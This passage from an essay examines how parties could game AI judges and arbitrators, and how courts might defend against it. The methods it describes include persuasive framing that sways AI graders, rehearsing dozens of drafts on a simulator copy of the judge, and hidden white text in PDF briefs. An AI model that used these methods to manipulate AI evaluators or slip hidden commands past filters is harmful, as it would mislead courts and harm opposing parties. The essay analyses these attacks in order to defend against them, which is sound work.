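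*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites two further studies of aid for the poor. One found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. The other found that collecting more indicators of poverty can make matters worse if officials are corrupt, because it becomes harder to verify who qualifies.

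Verification is hardest on honest people who lack the right papers or have to get a mistaken record corrected.

Penalties have the weakest record, mainly because they depend on detection. Google, for example, missed J.C. Penney's links for months. Enforcement can also teach people how to cheat. The 2020 paper cites a study of fish sellers in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered species helped sellers learn how inspectors worked and evade them better.

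Penalties also hurt an honest person more than any other defence does when the assessor makes a mistake. Genuine patients and news publishers have both faced that risk. ETS instead paid for a human to read suspicious essays. The reader could still give full marks, so an honest candidate with an odd essay lost nothing.

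## Which weaknesses carry over to AI judges

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator started with construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Suppose a builder uses it to claim $80,000 from a client who won't pay because the work finished late. The builder can't change the completion date, but writes the brief, chooses the exhibits and may be able to test both on a similar system first. How much this helps the builder depends on which weaknesses of the older systems an AI judge shares.

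### Proxies in a well-written brief

Padding the brief with rare words, as BABEL did, wouldn't help, because current models detect nonsense and repetition. An AI judge may still respond to subtler features that usually accompany a good case, such as confident writing. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that AI graders often gave flawed solutions higher scores when persuasive language was added to the same content. It tested seven techniques inspired by Aristotle, and combining them strengthened the effect. The graders are now old and weren't deciding lawsuits, but the result suggests that a model can understand a text and still reward its style.

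It is often hard to tell whether a feature of a brief persuades an AI judge or just tends to appear in strong cases. Suttle and Lillis found that advocates won less often when their main argument appealed to the purpose of a law instead of its text. But they point out that lawyers may turn to purpose mainly when the text is against them. If so, the builder would gain nothing by rewriting every purpose argument as a textual one. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its arguments, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three. This hints that the choice matters, though GPT-5.1 may also have been better in other ways.

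A stronger AI judge should be harder to fool, but a model's size is a poor guide to its strength. Wang trained a small model to get various AI judges to accept its maths answers. Among judges of about the same size from three developers, the rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by between 37% and 85% of its initial value. A court would therefore have to test the particular model it means to use by having people or programs try to fool it.

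All forms of AI judge can be swayed to some degree by the tone of a brief. A human judge who reads the brief as well as the system's draft can discount the tone, but one who reads only the system's summary can't tell whether its confident tone is based on the contract or carried over from the builder's brief.

### Picking the best of many drafts

Rehearsal is probably a bigger problem for AI judges than it was for most older systems. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". One party uploads both sides' arguments and evidence, corrects the system's list of issues and receives a simulated decision with reasons. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page lists "testing strategies" among its uses, before or during a case.

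Much of this is useful and fair. A builder who learns that the claim is weak may settle, saving both sides money, and one who learns that a document is missing can supply it. The law firm Dechert suggests that lawyers consider using a simulator to test what the AI arbitrator can do. But the builder could also use a simulator to try 50 versions of the same argument and file whichever one wins.

Suppose the builder's case is weak, and only 5% of the drafts that a language model might write would persuade the AI judge. The builder tries n drafts on an exact copy of the judge. If each draft has a 5% chance regardless of what happened to the others, the chance that at least one wins is

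1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each draft in a weak case has a 5% chance of winning, and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 wins is 92%. But the drafts probably aren't independent, because they all describe the same contract and the same delay. If one loses because the contract is clear, the others probably will too. Suppose instead that no draft can win in 80% of weak cases, and a quarter of drafts can win in the other 20%. The average is still 5%, but extra drafts soon stop helping because at most 20% of weak cases can be won.

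| Drafts tried | Chance of a winning draft if drafts are independent | Chance if most weak cases can't be won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 20% |

Even on the second assumption, rehearsal makes a weak case four times as likely to succeed.

Real cases seem closer to the second assumption. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which GPT-4.1 decided five disputed legal questions, with 2,000 rewordings. The share of rewordings that changed the verdict was at most 1.8% and 3.0% for two of the questions, 2% to 9% for a third, and 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% for the other two. All five were among the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, so verdicts in ordinary cases would presumably vary less. But 1.8% of 2,000 is still up to 36 rewordings, and a party needs only one that changes the verdict. A real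 party can reword only its own brief, which should make the verdict harder to change.

Some of the variation may also be luck. If the judge gives different answers to the same draft, one that won in rehearsal may lose in the real case, so the builder has to run each promising draft several times. Gandall and colleagues, who made Arbitrus, write that random variation doesn't affect the part of the system that chooses the winner. That would make its decisions more consistent, but a builder with an exact copy would then need only one successful rehearsal.

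Gandall and colleagues accept that a party with access to advance rulings could "query the machine for hours" to find a way around a contract. They add that companies are more likely to do this than consumers, who are busy with their own lives.

Cost used to limit this kind of preparation. Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* reports that American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, so a thousand drafts at an hour each would cost $292,000. A language model can write them for very little. Lawyers have always practised on colleagues, but a colleague isn't a copy of the judge and is unlikely to still have an open mind by the fortieth draft.

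The builder still has to guess what the client will say and supply that side in the simulator, so the brief may end up tuned to a reply the client never makes. Rehearsal should therefore work best for a party who files last or whose opponent doesn't answer at all.

Public courts may not sell a simulator of their AI judges, and some, as in Brazil, build their own systems. This offers limited protection against gaming, because answers tuned to one AI grader also scored higher with another in the Swiss law exam experiment.

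### One model, many cases

A phrase that works on one human judge may annoy the next. But if one model handles every small claim in a country, a phrase that works on it works everywhere, and whoever finds it can use it repeatedly or sell it.

This favours parties who are often in court. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that the Los Angeles trial court reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who haven't answered a debt claim. A company that files thousands of these requests has good reason to study how the court's software responds, while a debtor with one case has hardly any. Similarly, consultants with hundreds of clients learned more about Google than a florist with one website could.

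Using a different model in each court would help only if the models had different weaknesses. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 26 models and a group of people 25 questions about whether behaviour was legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked the people's, but they varied less and tended to favour governments and corporations. This shows that many models can lean the same way even when nobody has gamed them. Human judges' leanings vary more and may partly cancel out across a court system.

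A shared model has one advantage: the operator can correct a known weakness in every court at once. Gandall and colleagues rely on this. When a party dislikes a ruling, they propose amending the model instead of allowing an appeal. The amendment helps later parties, but the ruling still stands against the party who lost.

### Reasons and secrecy

A court has to give the losing party reasons, while Google doesn't have to tell a site's owner why a page dropped in its rankings. According to a list that Suttle and Lillis quote, a fair hearing includes a decision based only on material that the parties could see and answer, and reasons that address their arguments.

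Every reasoned decision gives some indication of what persuades the judge. A law firm with a few hundred decisions from one AI judge could train a model to imitate it. *The Judge Variable* (2025) does something similar with human judges, training a separate model on each identified judge's decisions. A court might still keep its exact instructions to the model secret, but a losing party could argue that it needs them to challenge the decision, as the plaintiffs in *Randy's Trucking* did over test data.

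Secrecy is easier to maintain in private arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* points out that users of the Resolution Simulator can question its output but can't meaningfully test its method the way opposing lawyers would. A party can learn by trial and error what works but not why, so the advantage goes to whoever can make the most attempts.

### An opponent who reads the brief

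Courts also have protections that most of the older systems lacked. Nobody read BABEL's essays on behalf of the other candidates, but the client will read the builder's brief and has every reason to point out its flaws. If the builder exaggerates how much rain fell in March, the client can produce the weather records. Courts can also overturn decisions on appeal and punish lawyers who lie.

Having an opponent is probably the most useful of these protections, because the opponent knows the facts and pays for the checking. In one of the Brazilian cases, the other side's law firm found the hidden text.

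Sanctions work best when somebody can prove the offence. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman note in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that courts have punished a number of lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented. That offence is easy to prove because anyone can look up whether a case exists. There is no similar way to check whether a lawyer chose a sentence because it won 38 of 40 rehearsals with an AI judge. No rule clearly forbids doing so either, and lawyers choose sentences for their effect on human judges every day.

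### Cases that nobody answers

These protections are weakest in small cases. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt claims. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. The files average about 55 pages, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

Worledge and colleagues checked 188 cases in which debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect on them, had won this way. In 4% the court should have refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old. In 10% it should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. An opponent would probably have raised some of these points.

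Many people who do respond have no lawyer. In about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts, at least one person can't afford one. They may not notice when the other side misquotes a contract, and an appeal may cost more than the claim is worth. The threat of disbarment also doesn't deter people who represent themselves, because they have no law licence.

But small, simple cases are also where automation looks most attractive. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes small claims over defective goods as an ideal setting for it, given proper safeguards. The suggestion is reasonable because the law is fairly settled and the stakes are low. However, an AI judge in these cases would often have only one side's account to work from. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, only the strongest models mostly resisted a one-sided argument, so the choice of model matters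 most here.

AI can also make default cases safer. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether a sworn declaration supports the claimed balance. It recommends an answer on each requirement and cites the page it relied on, and a human decides. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

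A checklist like this is harder to game through writing style than an open question about who should win. A company that knows the assistant looks for a signed declaration has to file one. It could still file a false one, or have somebody sign hundreds without reading them (robo-signing). The experiment used cases that companies filed in 2023 and 2024, before the assistant existed, so nobody wrote them to get past it.

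### How human judges compare

These weaknesses are a reason to reject AI judges only if human judges do better. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2011 study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges ate. The order of the cases may explain part of this. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced judges' sentences at least as much as precedent did.

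*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a study of how judges decide whom to jail before trial. Stricter judges jailed more people, but the extra people came from every level of predicted risk instead of mainly the highest. The review also reports a comparison in which a risk tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did without the tool, so the evidence on whether machines do better than judges is mixed.

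For a more direct comparison, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases that earlier researchers had given to people. The incriminating evidence came first in some versions and last in others. Some versions also asked for an interim view of the defendant's guilt before the final one.

The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments. Giving an interim view affected them too, though not in the same way as it affected people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Instructions meant to reduce these biases didn't reliably work. On this evidence, AI judges share a weakness with people, and newer models have less of it. Both models are now well behind the best available.

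Litigants also look for favourable human judges, and those who can choose a court may file in one whose judges tend to rule their way. Gandall and colleagues describe a similar problem in arbitration, where an arbitrator who always rules against a big company can expect the company to choose someone else next time. They argue that the risk of losing work would not influence a machine, and that if its makers rigged it, the code would leave "a paper trail".

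This solves only part of the problem. A firm that sells AI arbitration also wants repeat customers, and in consumer contracts the company usually chooses the arbitrator. A rule that the company always wins could be found in the code, but a mild preference for companies that a model picked up in training, like the one in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, could not, so somebody has to test for it.

AI judges are at least easy to test. *The Judge Variable* notes that the obvious way to study human judges would be to give several of them identical files, but that judges tend to take offence at the idea. A court can have an AI judge decide the same file a thousand times, and can use the results to find weaknesses before the parties do.

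### The case for AI judges

The law professor Volokh (2019) makes the best-known argument for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots*. He thinks we should assess judges by what they produce rather than how they produce it. He proposes a test in which an AI system and, say, ten average human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts assesses the opinions without knowing which is which. He would consider the system good enough if it did at least as well as the average human, because it would replace an average judge, not an ideal one. It would also be cheaper and faster, so more people could afford to bring a case.

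The panel would judge opinions on questions of law by how persuasive they are. Volokh reasons that a program that can write persuasive briefs could also serve as a judge, by writing the best argument for each possible result and choosing the most persuasive.

Much of this is convincing, especially the comparison with average judges. Arbel adds that if AI lets many more people file claims, courts that refuse to use it may have to cope by raising fees or narrowing people's rights.

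In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes the philosophical reply that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would rest on correlations with things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh could answer that this objection is about method and that only results matter.

Gaming strengthens Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, because litigants can change their syntax. A correlation that predicts well while lawyers write for human judges may stop predicting well once they write for the machine. An AI judge's win in Volokh's competition would prove little if the briefs came from lawyers who had never used the system, just as e-rater's agreement with human readers proves little when the essays were written in good faith. A fair test would need briefs from lawyers who had spent months practising on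 the system.

Persuasiveness is also an awkward standard for a system whose main skill is writing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that the output of AI evaluators often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong. A panel of experts might notice the errors, but only if they checked the reasoning against the file instead of just reading the opinion.

Volokh also suggests giving AI systems authority gradually. If judges consistently adopt an AI assistant's drafts, the assistant could eventually decide cases itself. But a busy judge may adopt a draft because it is already written, so the adoption rate would depend on judges' workload as well as the quality of the drafts.

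Volokh says AI judges should be accepted only if they are adequately protected against hacking, and that the focus should be on such practical concerns, including the exploitation of unexpected glitches. This protection is harder to achieve than it was for e-rater, because people looking for glitches can now use language models to help them.

### Reading only the visible page

The simplest safeguard is against hidden text. *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* explains that a PDF can contain both an image of the page and a separate layer of text. People look at the image, while software usually reads the text layer, where white or tiny characters look like any others. A court can have its software turn each page into an image and read only what is visible.

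This should stop most white text. Faint grey text might survive, so the court could also compare the two layers and flag differences. The résumé researchers' tool for this would have cost about 1.4 cents a résumé. Even at that price per page, a 55-page file would cost less than a dollar. Scanning errors and other harmless differences would cause some false alarms, so a person should check the flagged text before anyone accuses a lawyer.

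Arbitrus instead uses a program to rewrite each query to protect against hidden commands, with a final human reviewer as the second line of defence, according to a footnote in Gandall and colleagues' paper. The footnote doesn't explain how much the reviewer checks. Rewriting might also remove some of the builder's carefully tested phrasing, which reading the visible page can't do. But the rewriting program has to read the original, so somebody could try to fool that program instead.

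### Changing the order

It looks practical to run each case twice, swapping the order of the parties, and pass it to a human if the result changes. With the large commercial models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, a human would have had to decide 11% to 18% of hard cases, and the share should be lower for easier cases.

The order of the evidence is harder to control for than the order of the parties. Two parties can appear in only two orders, but ten exhibits can appear in 3,628,800, so a court could run the AI judge on a random sample of them. These checks don't stop a party from testing its own drafts on the judge with the parties in both orders and filing one that wins either way.

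### Asking several models

In a 2024 case, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, put the same question to several chatbots and looked for what their many answers had in common. In an earlier opinion, he had listed manipulation by litigants among the drawbacks of using such models.

How much a majority vote among models helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they are all wrong in the same cases, the majority is still wrong in 10%.

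The evidence on panels of AI judges is mixed. Some of Suttle and Lillis's judges favoured the side that made more points and others favoured the side that made fewer, so adjusting the number of points would be less effective against a mixed panel. But voting would not remove the judges' shared lean towards corporations. The best panel would combine models that fail in different ways, and a court can identify those models only by testing them together.

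### Human review

Most AI judges rely on a human to catch what the AI misses. At the American Arbitration Association, the human arbitrator receives a case summary and a draft award, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. Dechert adds that both parties check the summary first. This is useful because each party has a reason to catch errors that favor the other. In a dispute between a builder and a client, for example, the client will notice if the summary repeats the builder's version of events.

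The reviewer sees the draft before making a decision, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. Deciding before seeing the draft doesn't fully solve this. They cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, where judges reached a decision and then asked a language model for reasons to support it. Because the reasons always agreed with the judge, errors in them were easy to overlook.

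How an AI system presents its answer also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that pointed to evidence the user could check worked better. A link to the completion certificate would help a reviewer of the builder's case more than three fluent paragraphs about delay.

ETS's original method for the GRE avoided both problems because the human reader and the machine scored each essay separately. A court could do the same with a random sample of cases by having a judge decide each one from the file before anyone sees the system's answer. The court would learn how often the two disagree, and whether the disagreements tend to favour the parties who file most often. Judges' time is expensive, but reviewing a few hundred cases a year would cost far less than reviewing them all.
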